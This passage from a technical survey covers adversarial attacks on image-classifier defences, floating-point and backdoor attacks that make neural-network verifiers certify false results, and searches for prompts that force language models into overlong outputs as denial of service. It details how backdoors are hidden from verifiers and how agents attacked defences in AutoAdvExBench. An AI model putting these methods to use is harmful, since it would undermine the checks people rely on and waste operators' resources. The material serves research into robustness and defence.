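All of this requires control over the training. Someone who receives a finished recurrent model can run interval bound propagation on it, but this will probably verify little or nothing, given the ordinary captioner's verified share of 0%. Linear bounds, which researchers have extended to recurrent networks, are more precise. The search for invariants described earlier is another option, but *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* covers only simple recurrent units and leaves LSTMs and GRUs to future work. Its approximation can also raise false alarms, because an invariant may allow stored values that the real network could never reach at that step.

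More recent work covers a wider range of models and specifications. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) presents a framework for systems of agents built from recurrent networks or state-space models, a newer kind of sequence model that also carries a hidden state forward. The framework accepts specifications with no time limit.

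## Image classifiers whose measured robustness fell under stronger attacks

Dathathri could prove that his captioners stop because he had trained them in a way that made the proof possible. For most image classifiers that researchers have proposed as robust, the only evidence is that an attack failed. The specification is usually that the classifier gives the right label to every image in the perturbation set, and a defence is any method meant to achieve this. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues wrote that other researchers soon refuted most papers proposing defences.

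### How far a weak attack can overstate accuracy

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines "obscurity" as a model's adversarial accuracy measured with a particular attack, minus its true adversarial accuracy. The true accuracy is usually unknown, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound on the obscurity. If a model classifies 75% of images correctly under one attack and 10% under another, the first attack overstated the true accuracy by at least 65 percentage points.

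They repeated the published tests of five defences and then ran stronger attacks. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes.

| Defence | Images and radius | Accuracy under the original kind of attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression before classifying | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | 1% |
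| A network that removes noise first | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which shifts the image towards typical training images | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | About 10% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | Just under 47% |

The noise-removing network had won a competition against more than 100 attacks, none of which had access to the model. Its developers computed altered images using the classifier alone, then passed them through the full system. But the noise remover is differentiable, so Uesato and colleagues ran projected gradient descent on the noise remover and classifier together. This changed the label of every image.

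The attack used on JPEG compression and PixelDefend needs no gradient. It shifts every pixel up or down at random by a small amount, then shifts each one the opposite way, and compares the model's outputs. Averaging thousands of these comparisons shows which way to move each pixel.

On the adversarially trained classifier, this attack did slightly worse than projected gradient descent, leaving accuracy at 51%. For only 0.2% of images did this attack succeed where projected gradient descent had failed. Uesato and colleagues chose the other four defences because they doubted the original tests, so four failures out of five doesn't estimate how often published figures are wrong. The PixelDefend result comes from only 100 images, compared with 1,000 for the others.

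### Gradients that vanish or mislead

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one year of ICLR, a major machine learning conference. None came with a proof of robustness, and their evaluations assumed an attacker who knows the whole model. Seven appeared robust because attacks could not use their gradients. The paper's attacks overcame six of these seven completely and one partly.

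One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000. A small change like this leaves the encoding the same, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues ran the real encoding to get the model's output, but computed the gradient as if each digit rose gradually from 0 to 1. Although this gradient was approximate, the counterexamples were genuine, because the real model misclassified them.

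At a radius of 0.031, about 8/255, the accuracy of a classifier that used only the encoding fell from 50% to 0%. With adversarial training added, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The attack used in training was too weak for the classifier to learn much from it.

A defence that resizes each image at random causes a different problem, because a gradient computed for one size may point the wrong way for the next. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws at each step, and accuracy with the defence fell from 32.8% to zero. The researchers who proposed the defence had called an attack over that many random choices computationally impossible.

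In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined a defence that blends each image with others before classifying it. The original evaluation averaged the altered images from several separate attacks, each ineffective by itself. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed the gradient through the blending at every step, which lowered accuracy from roughly 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the same classifier scored without the defence.

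Sometimes the gradient is correct only for a tiny region around the image. The k-winners defence keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the image alters which values are kept, so the output jumps. Tramèr and colleagues found the overall slope by averaging over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image. Their attack reduced accuracy from the reported 13.1% to 0% for the plain version, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

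A confident classifier can also hide its gradient by accident. The usual objective for an attack is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the right label y. Its gradient is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ p_i∇z_i, summed over the wrong labels i,

where z stands for the logits. As p_y approaches 1, every coefficient approaches zero. In one classifier that Tramèr and colleagues examined, the highest logit was near 0 and the others were near −200. A wrong label then has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, and the gradient becomes zero with it.

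Dividing all the logits by a constant restores some of the gradient without changing any label. On that classifier it lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%, and Tramèr and colleagues needed an objective based on how the classifier chooses its label to get below 0.5%. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, instead maximise

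−(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

Multiplying every logit by the same number leaves this ratio unchanged, so overconfidence alone cannot flatten it.

### Ten steps where 250 were needed

Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen defences, twelve for images and one for speech. In nearly every case, the defence's developers had already tried attacks designed for it. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen, using only well-known techniques. Usually they wrote a better objective for the attack and then chose a suitable way to optimise it.

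For one defence, most of the drop in measured accuracy came from better attack settings. It uses several classifiers trained to disagree about the wrong labels. Its reported accuracy was 48.4% at a radius of 0.01, against an attack that took ten steps, each a tenth of the radius. Ten such steps can move a pixel by at most one radius. An attack that starts from a random point may need to move a pixel by up to two radii, so it could run out of steps before reaching the best value.

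| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three restarts | 7% |
| A different attack added | 5% |
| That attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Running the attack for more than 250 steps did not lower the measured accuracy further, so the result could easily have been mistaken for the true accuracy. A different attack made the model misclassify most of the images it had still classified correctly. That attack starts from a distant image that the model already misclassifies, then moves along the border between labels towards the original image.

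### An objective that rewards the wrong change

Running an attack for more steps doesn't help if it maximises the wrong quantity. Another of the thirteen defences has a separate detector for each label. It chooses the label whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is low. The attack in its original paper tried to raise the highest score among the wrong labels. The example below shows this attack on an image of a cat, with invented scores.

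| Image | Cat score | Dog score | Original objective | Dog score minus cat score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5 | 3 | 3 | −2 | Cat |
| Altered image A | 8 | 6 | 6 | −2 | Cat |
| Altered image B | 3.5 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | Dog |

The original objective ranks A above B, even though the classifier labels A correctly and B incorrectly. Even a perfect search with no limit on the perturbation could therefore end at an image like A.

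Tramèr and colleagues used the difference between the scores as the objective until the wrong label scored highest, then raised that label's score so that the system would not reject the image. Accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, but it is unclear how much of the drop came from the change of objective, because they also ran the attack once for each of the nine wrong labels.

### Counting an image as failed if any attack succeeds

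An image counts as failed if any attack succeeds on it, because one violation refutes the specification at that input. Researchers should therefore combine attacks image by image. Taking the lowest accuracy under any single attack can overstate robustness, because different attacks can succeed on different images.

Suppose a classifier gets 70 of 100 images right under each of two attacks. It gets 70 right under both if the attacks succeed on the same 30 images, but only 40 if they succeed on entirely different images. Given only the two separate figures, the combined accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 70%. If the classifier gets ten of the images wrong even when they are unaltered, those ten count as failures under both attacks, so the lowest possible combined accuracy rises to 50%.

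Croce and Hein applied this rule in AutoAttack, the standard collection of four attacks: two versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, one that searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and a random search that uses no gradient. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy under each attack, in per cent. The first three rows are for CIFAR-10 at a radius of about 8/255, and the last is for handwritten digits at a radius of 0.3.

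| Classifier | Published | Gradient, cross-entropy | Gradient, ratio objective | Smallest change | Random search | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners, adversarially trained | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Classifier with vanishing gradients | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Standard adversarial training | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
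| Digit classifier trained for proofs | 96.38 | 95.32 | 94.88 | 96.84 | 93.97 | 93.96 |

The search for the smallest change did not lower the accuracy of k-winners, which is 79.28% on unaltered images. The cross-entropy attack barely lowered the accuracy of the classifier in the second row. In both cases, another of the four attacks worked well. Combining all four usually lowered accuracy only slightly more than the best single attack did, so the main benefit was not having to know in advance which attack would work.

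Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 classifiers without random components. The accuracy they measured was lower than the published figure for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 and by more than 30 for eight. For the remaining classifier, whose published evaluation had used 180 restarts, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure.

The rule must be applied carefully when a model's output varies randomly between runs. Tramèr and colleagues found a digit classifier that misclassified unaltered images in 5% to 10% of runs. If each run has a 10% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in 20 runs is 88%, even if the attack does nothing. For such models, Croce and Hein average over five runs. Athalye and colleagues checked that their results held even when they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image in all ten of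 ten runs.

### Signs of a weak attack

Some of these faults were visible in the original results. The simplest warning sign that Athalye and colleagues list is that a random search finds counterexamples where a gradient attack does not, even though an attacker who can use gradients has more information and should do better. Random search lowered the accuracy of k-winners to 20.44%, while the better gradient attack lowered it only to 32.34%. Thermometer encoding showed a similar sign in its own paper, where images altered to fool another model lowered accuracy to 67% and the direct attack lowered it only to 80%. A small difference is weaker evidence of a fault. Random search was the strongest single attack on all nine digit classifiers that Croce and Hein tested, including the one trained for proofs, where it led by less than a percentage point.

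Accuracy under attack should also fall as the perturbation set grows, because the larger set contains all the counterexamples in the smaller one and can contain more. An attack that does no better with a much larger set is probably missing counterexamples.

With no limit on the perturbation, accuracy should reach zero or close to it, because an attacker can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. At a limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the plain grey one described earlier, so the true accuracy is at most 10% if there are ten equally common labels. A paper proposing a defence built on error-correcting codes nevertheless reported nearly 40% at that limit, and presented the decline to that level as evidence that the gradients were sound. Tramèr and colleagues concluded from the same figure that something was blocking the gradients, and found a chain of exponentials and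 logarithms that made the arithmetic unstable. After they removed this chain and made a few other improvements, their attack lowered accuracy at a limit of 0.031 from a reported 57% to below 5%.

The last two signs don't apply directly to termination. Every useful classifier gives different labels to different images, but a captioner can stop in time on every image, as Dathathri's nearly did even at a radius of 0.5. Wang and colleagues' attack with unrestricted embeddings was informative because it succeeded; a failure would have been ambiguous.

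The last check is to run the attack for longer, by doubling the steps or adding restarts. If this finds new counterexamples, the reported accuracy is too high. The defence whose accuracy fell from 48% to 0% would have failed this check immediately.

### A classifier that would pass every check

An attack can pass all these checks and still miss counterexamples. Suppose someone takes a fairly robust CIFAR-10 classifier, with pixel values stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and modifies it to return a wrong label whenever the first 100 values are odd or even in a certain secret pattern.

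Matching the pattern never requires changing a value by more than 1, so at a radius of 8/255 every perturbation set contains a counterexample and the true accuracy is zero. A random image has about one chance in 10³⁰ of matching, and the gradient doesn't lead toward the pattern, because the rule has no effect until the whole pattern is in place. The attack would therefore report the same accuracy as before somebody added the rule. Running it for more steps would find nothing new, and the measured accuracy would fall in the normal way as the radius grows, because the original classifier still makes its ordinary mistakes.

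The accuracy of k-winners with adversarial training was 18.50% under AutoAttack and 0.16% under an attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for that defence, although the two groups may not have tested the same network. Croce and Hein, who developed AutoAttack, recommend it as a minimum test. On a defence with separate detectors, doubling the attack's steps and adding restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that they were probably close to the true figure, but noted that without a proof the evidence would always be empirical.

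The digit classifier in the table has a verified accuracy of 93.32%. If the verifier is sound, no future attack on the same test images can lower its measured accuracy under attack, 93.96%, by more than 0.64 points. The 44.04% for standard adversarial training has no proven lower bound. It has held up well, falling by about three points over years of attacks, but confidence in it depends on how much effort researchers have put into those attacks.

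### Automated attacks since 2020

Tests of new defences have become more uniform. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, covered more than 120 defended models by 2022. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known accuracy, which can reflect stronger results from other attacks.

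Tramèr and colleagues had argued that adapting an attack to a defence cannot be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do it. Each model received the code of a defence, tools for running programs and 1,000 images to alter, and had to bring the defence's accuracy below half of its original value.

The researchers began with 211 papers that had public code, but could get the defences from only 46 of them to run, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. These 46 papers gave 51 implementations. Another 24 came from a self-study course that used known defences rewritten to be easy to analyse.

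Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke the most research implementations, 11 of 51, and 13 of the 24 exercises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 exercises but fewer research implementations, either six or nine (the paper gives both numbers). These models are now several generations old, so the counts are a poor guide to what an automated attacker could do in late 2026.

The best agent got 31 of the 51 defences to run in a form it could attack, and obtained a gradient for 22. A single gradient step worked on 13, and the full attack on 11. When the gradient was misleading, the agent never found a way to repair it.

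Most of the 40 failures therefore came before the agent had tested the defence. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the models kept calling functions that version does not have.

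## Counterexamples to results that a verifier had certified

The classifiers above lost accuracy because the only evidence for them was that earlier attacks had failed. A proof should rule this out. If someone still finds an input in the perturbation set that makes the model violate the specification, either the proof is wrong or it applies to a slightly different model from the one that ran. Researchers have found many such inputs. Some revealed programming errors in verifiers, and others exploited the way computers round numbers.

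### A margin that depends on the order of addition

Verifiers usually analyse an idealised network that computes with real numbers. A computer rounds the result of every operation to a fixed number of significant digits, about 7 in the common 32-bit format and 16 in the 64-bit format.

A classifier's margin is the logit of the right label minus the highest wrong logit. If the margin on some altered image is the sum of 300, 0.4, −300 and −0.3, it equals 0.1 in real arithmetic, so the classifier labels the image correctly. On a machine that keeps only three significant digits, the result depends on the order in which the machine adds the numbers.

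| Order | After two numbers | After three | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 + 0.4 − 300 − 0.3 | 300.4, rounded to 300 | 0 | −0.3 | Wrong |
| 300 − 300 + 0.4 − 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Right |

A verifier that proves the margin positive has made no mathematical mistake, yet a machine that uses the first order returns the wrong label.

A unit in a real network may add up hundreds of products, and the rounding error can change with the order of addition, which depends on the hardware and the software library. These errors are tiny compared with the numbers being added, so they matter only if the margin is very close to zero or if very large numbers cancel. A captioner has the same weakness, because rounding can determine which token it picks when the end token and a digit are nearly tied.

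Verifiers also round numbers. Solvers for integer programs typically work with rounded numbers and don't guarantee the size of the error. This caveat also applies to the 30-minute proofs for the digit captioner.

### Images at the edge of a proof

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) targeted MIPVerify, the complete verifier from *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, by searching for margins close to zero. They trained two small classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10. For each classifier, they drew 32 test images from those on which MIPVerify had proved that the label cannot change.

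They first darkened each image until the proof only just succeeded, so that a further darkening of one ten-millionth would have made the proof fail. They then used the verifier to find an altered version of the darkened image whose margin was almost the smallest possible. They ran the actual network on that version and made random changes of up to 0.0000002 to its pixels, keeping any that reduced the margin. Changes this small hardly affect the margin in exact arithmetic, but they change the rounding errors, so the search could select the most harmful rounding errors.

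They repeated the last step for five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. The table shows how many of the 32 images yielded a counterexample.

| Method | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication on a CPU | 2 | 16 |
| PyTorch's default on a CPU | 3 | 12 |
| Matrix multiplication on a GPU | 1 | 7 |
| Implicit matrix multiplication on a GPU | 3 | 6 |
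| Winograd's method on a GPU | 7 | 25 |

That makes 82 counterexamples in 320 cases. Winograd's method, which is faster but has larger rounding errors, accounts for 32 of them. In 18 cases the last step was unnecessary, because the verifier's altered image was already a counterexample on the real network.

Jia and Rinard had darkened every image until the verifier could only just certify it, so the 82 cases don't show that a quarter of certified test images have counterexamples. Most of the original images may have margins far larger than any rounding error. But an attacker who can choose the images can darken them in the same way.

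Jia and Rinard argue that leaving some slack, for example by proving the specification at a radius of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, is not a general solution. Nobody has shown how large the verifier's errors can be, and the network's designer can make them larger.

Jia and Rinard demonstrated this on CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses linear bounds. These bounds are loose, which leaves some slack against rounding errors. CROWN proved the specification for 29 of the 32 original digit images and for none of the darkened ones. They therefore built a network for it in which one of the two logits is always 0.0000001. The other logit comes from a ReLU that is always off in real arithmetic, although its input can rise exactly to zero. CROWN proved that the label never changes, but with all five methods they found inputs on which rounding errors switched the ReLU on and changed the label.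 Multiplying both logits by ten million would make them look ordinary.

### A backdoor that the verifier missed

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) uses large numbers that cancel. One unit in its network computes ω − ω + 1, where ω is a number such as 10¹⁷. In this order the answer is 1. Adding the 1 before subtracting ω gives 0, because 64-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds ω + 1 back to ω.

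They made the network add the 1 last. The solvers inside MIPVerify use their own order of addition, which lost the 1 to rounding. In this case the network that users run agrees with real arithmetic, and the verifier is wrong.

In the simplest version, the network has one input between 0 and 1, and this unit decides the label. The unit outputs 1 for the lower half of the range and 0 for almost all of the upper half, so a specification that the label never changes is false. Zombori and colleagues tried 8,500 combinations of settings with three solvers, and every time MIPVerify reported that no violation existed. A weight of 10¹⁷ would look suspicious to anyone inspecting the network, so they also spread it over up to 50 layers, where the typical weight is about 2. MIPVerify still missed the violation with all three solvers in more than 92% of cases at the smallest ω and in every case at larger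 ones.

They then added the unit as a hidden switch to the convolutional digit classifier from the earlier comparison of attacks and proofs. The original classifier had a true accuracy of 95.62% at a radius of 0.1. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the modified classifier adds one to its answer, so it labels a 3 as a 4. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, so accuracy on unaltered images stayed at 98.11%.

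MIPVerify again returned 95.62%, but the true accuracy was now zero, so verified accuracy was no longer a lower bound on true accuracy. Brightening one pixel and running the classifier once is enough to refute any of these proofs. Even a random search would have found the backdoor, because a top left pixel drawn at random between 0 and 0.1 exceeds 0.05 half the time, and ten random images per digit would almost certainly include one that triggers the switch. A trigger spread over many pixels, like the secret pattern of odd and even values described earlier, would be much harder to find by random search.

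As a defence, Zombori and colleagues suggest randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion before verification. This didn't affect the classifier's accuracy, but the two copies of ω then differ by about 10⁸ instead of cancelling, so the 1 is negligible. About half the time the difference is negative and the switch stays off permanently. Otherwise the switch still works, but the verifier can now detect it. In one such test, MIPVerify detected the backdoor for 98.3% of test images. Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks are possible.

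The same trick can work against a verifier that makes no errors. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 0, while in 64-bit it equals 1, the correct answer. If a network's label depends on this sum, the label can be wrong on a customer's 32-bit machine even when a proof about the idealised network is correct and every test on an inspector's 64-bit machine agrees with it.

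### Planting a counterexample in advance

Verifiers also have ordinary bugs, which can be hard to notice because nothing contradicts a wrong proof unless an attack finds a counterexample. In the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every case in a set of image transformers, and no other tool found a counterexample to any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound.

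Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, created test cases with specifications they knew were false. They generated random inputs of 10 to 75 numbers and randomly assigned each input one of two labels. For half of these inputs, they chose a point near a corner of the perturbation set, where every number had changed by at least 98% of the radius. They then trained a network to give the wrong label at each chosen point but the right label on every altered input that an attack could find.

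Plain adversarial training, which uses only the latest altered inputs from the attack, left no counterexample hidden. Training on the 300 most recent altered inputs for each test input worked much better. Stopping training on the chosen point once the wrong label led by 0.01 also helped, since a larger lead makes the point easier for attacks to find. For one kind of network, this raised the average number of hidden counterexamples from 1.2 to 10 out of 10.

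The result is a small pocket of wrong answers, with little gradient to guide a search towards it. In one of the two networks that Zhou and colleagues measured, the perturbation radius was 0.5, but the nearest correctly labelled input was on average 0.00026 away from the planted point. They kept a counterexample only if neither AutoAttack nor projected gradient descent with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each found it. Of the 260 counterexamples they planted in 26 networks, 206 passed. They also included 260 inputs with no planted counterexample, so that verifier developers couldn't assume every specification was false.

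Any proof that a verifier reports for one of the 206 is false, as running the network on the planted input shows. Judging by the percentages that Zhou and colleagues report, α,β-CROWN and another verifier, NeuralSAT, each produced up to 10 false proofs, depending on their settings, and the 2023 version of Marabou produced 29.

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause. Both compute their bounds with the library auto_LiRPA, which mishandled layers that average small patches of an image. It treated the distance between neighbouring patches as always equal to their width, and gave wrong bounds without warning when the two differed. Comparing the verifiers might not have revealed the bug, because both could return the same false result. The library's developers have since fixed it. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect the way it interacts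 with an external solver.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, but this is weak evidence that they are sound, because a verifier that always timed out would also give none. Neither proved anything on the networks with averaging layers, even for inputs without a planted counterexample.

The benchmark is also insensitive to small errors. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by making their perturbation sets and intermediate ranges too narrow. No false proof appeared until the ranges were 26% to 50% too narrow, depending on the network and the verifier. Rounding errors are many orders of magnitude smaller, so a verifier could pass this benchmark and still be vulnerable to Jia and Rinard's attacks.

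### Replaying counterexamples in the 2026 competition

When verifiers disagree, the organisers of the annual neural network verification competition replay the reported counterexamples. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes stricter rules for these replays.

Earlier competitions accepted inputs that lay slightly outside the permitted set, to allow for rounding. This made the set larger, so one tool could prove a specification, another could submit a "counterexample" from just outside the original set, and both could be counted as correct. In 2026 the input had to lie exactly within the set. The organisers ran it on a CPU with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for running networks, and treated the output in one of three ways:

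- If the output broke the specification exactly, the tool earned its points, and the counterexample refuted any proof by another tool.
- If the output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earned its points, but other tools' proofs stood.
- Otherwise, the counterexample was invalid.

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this does not settle every borderline case, because ONNX Runtime also rounds. Fixing its version makes the verdict repeatable.

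The penalty for a wrong answer is still 15 times the reward for a right one, so a guess raises a tool's expected score only if it has more than a 93.75% chance of being right. In practice, the penalty deters false proofs less than this implies, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and can penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

The main track had 3,373 cases, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. The table shows the results for five of the 13 tools. "Remaining" includes timeouts, wrong answers and cases a tool did not attempt. The last column counts answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

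| Tool | Proved | Violated | Remaining | Wrong or invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 265 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 694 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 736 | 94 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2,814 | 2 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the cases, so the tools together left at most 209 unsolved. Agate, a newcomer, gave 955 wrong or invalid answers. Its developer reports that a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples, an error that replaying them is designed to catch.

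The proofs had no comparable check. SobolBox, which still treats a failed search as a proof, received credit for 204 of them. Vibecheck, which came second, was built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Its record of no wrong answers is some evidence that its proofs are correct, since a dozen other tools were working on the same cases and could have found a counterexample. But the counterexamples planted by Zhou and colleagues show how easily existing tools can miss one.

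The competition now also includes cases from SoundnessBench. According to Kaulen and colleagues, all the cases used in 2025 had counterexamples, so any reported proof probably indicated a bug. However, developers who know this can avoid the penalty by never reporting a proof for those cases, even if their verifier is unsound.

### Proofs that allow for rounding

A verifier can allow for rounding by rounding its lower limits down and its upper limits up. On the three-digit machine, it would put 300 + 0.4 between 300 and 301. Subtracting 300 leaves a range from 0 to 1, and subtracting 0.3 leaves −0.3 to 0.7. The lower limit is negative, so the verifier correctly gives no proof, since the machine does return −0.3. For the other order of addition, the same method gives exactly 0.1 and a valid proof.

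Such a proof therefore applies only to the ways of running the network that the verifier has allowed for. Jia and Rinard note that some incomplete verifiers already track rounding like this, but that switching to Winograd's method or to a less precise number format can invalidate their results. They recommend that developers state which implementations a proof covers. PyRAT's developers claim that it accounts for rounding correctly when it runs on a CPU. In the 2026 competition it ran on a machine with a GPU, so its 1,586 proofs there may not have that guarantee.

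Exact fractions would remove rounding from the verifier but not from the network, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that runs networks in exact arithmetic. They also suggest restricting weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed step sizes. Whole numbers, for example, have the same sum in any order of addition, as long as the machine has enough digits to store every intermediate value.

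### Certificates that a separate program can check

Checking a counterexample takes one run of the model, but accepting a proof normally means trusting the verifier's code and every library it uses. Some verifiers reduce the amount of code one has to trust by also producing a certificate, a record of the proof that a separate and much simpler program can check.

A certificate could record the earlier proof that y ≤ 0.6 for the toy network, where y = h₁ − h₂, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, 2x − 1), by giving a reason for each case:

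- If the first ReLU is off, h₁ is 0. Since h₂ ≥ 0, y is at most 0.
- If the first ReLU is on, h₁ is x. Adding half of h₂ ≥ 0 to half of h₂ ≥ 2x − 1 gives h₂ ≥ x − 0.5, so y is at most 0.5.

In a large network, a verifier may need a long search to find the right cases and fractions. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility and the sums are correct, which it can do in exact arithmetic. If the verifier made a mistake during its search, the check fails.

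The checker still needs a correct description of the network. If it had relied on auto_LiRPA to interpret the averaging layers, it would have accepted the false proofs. A certificate in exact arithmetic also applies only to the idealised network, so it would not have ruled out the counterexamples that Jia and Rinard found on real hardware.

Zhou and colleagues note that each proof-producing method works only with a particular verifier, so it cannot test most others. The competition does not yet require certificates, although Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them for proofs as a longer-term goal.

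## Overlong outputs from large language models

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, write one token at a time until they produce an end token, just as the captioners did. Anyone who makes a model write for too long wastes its operator's computing time, so researchers study overlong outputs as a form of denial of service, an attack that overloads a service until it becomes slow or unavailable. Nearly all the evidence comes from attacks. It is harder to interpret than the captioner results because these models usually pick tokens at random and many of the tested prompts were not made by altering an existing prompt.

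### Searching for prompts from scratch

*Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared two automated attacks on small open models. Both treated each model as a black box, using prompts and outputs but no gradients or logits, though they also used the model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.

Their first attack, EOGen, is an evolutionary search over prompts of three to seven English-word tokens. Each round runs the model once on each of 20 prompts, keeps the ten with the best scores, and replaces the rest with recombined and randomly altered copies. The scores depend mainly on output length. A full search takes 500 rounds, or about 10,000 queries. For DeepSeek-Coder, a programming model, they had less computing time and stopped after 387 rounds, or 7,740 queries.

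The three models in this test have a context window of 4,096 tokens, nominally the most text they can handle at once. Manu and colleagues let each output run up to 16,384 tokens, four times that length. After the search, they ran each saved prompt ten more times. For comparison, they ran 100 prompts of three to seven random words 34 times each. The table shows the percentage of outputs that reached each length.

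| Model | Prompts | At least 4,096 tokens | At least 8,192 | 16,384 (the cap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | EOGen | 52.1% | 25.2% | 6.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | Random words | 13.9% | 5.2% | 1.3% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | EOGen | 17.4% | 4.5% | 0.7% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Random words | 14.0% | 4.6% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | EOGen | 13.3% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | Random words | 16.3% | 5.8% | 1.8% |

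The search clearly helped on Phi-3, but on the other two models random words did about as well. Manu and colleagues nevertheless write that EOGen outperformed every baseline on all three.

The method of collecting prompts may explain the weak results. The code saves a prompt when its output exceeds 8,192 tokens, so a prompt that produces such an output only one time in 20 can be saved by chance, and it will still do so only one time in 20 when retested. If the retest used these saved prompts, each had already produced an output of that length at least once, yet only 4.5% of the new LLaMA-2 outputs were that long. At the 5.8% rate for random words, 7,740 queries on DeepSeek-Coder would have produced about 450 outputs of that length, and the search saved 524 prompts.

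EOGen's prompts are strings of unrelated words rather than slightly altered versions of an original prompt. The natural specification covers every prompt of three to seven English words, and a single overrun refutes it. Counting how many of the saved prompts overran would describe the prompts the search collected, not how the model behaves around typical inputs.

Manu and colleagues also appended the saved prompts to ordinary instructions, which does supply test inputs. On LLaMA-2, 25.4% of the resulting outputs reached 4,096 tokens, compared with 4.7% for instructions alone. They report percentages of all outputs, but not how many instructions had at least one overrun.

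### How the length limit changes the result

The second attack, RL-GOAL, uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach a small network to write prefixes of up to 64 tokens. Manu and colleagues trained it against LLaMA-2-7B only, then tested it on four models with 1,000 runs each. On LLaMA-2-7B they also tried an untrained network that picks tokens at random.

| Model | Prefix | At least one context window | At least two | Reached 16,384 tokens without stopping |
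|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | None | 12.8% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Random tokens | 64.2% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | RL-GOAL | 88.2% | 36.0% | 28.7% |
| Phi-3-mini | None | 16.4% | 7.8% | 2.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | RL-GOAL | 79.4% | 64.3% | 46.0% |
| LLaMA-2-13B-chat | None | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LLaMA-2-13B-chat | RL-GOAL | 35.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | None | 20.8% | 10.9% | 1.8% |
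| Pythia-6.9B | RL-GOAL | 72.9% | 13.6% | 0.3% |

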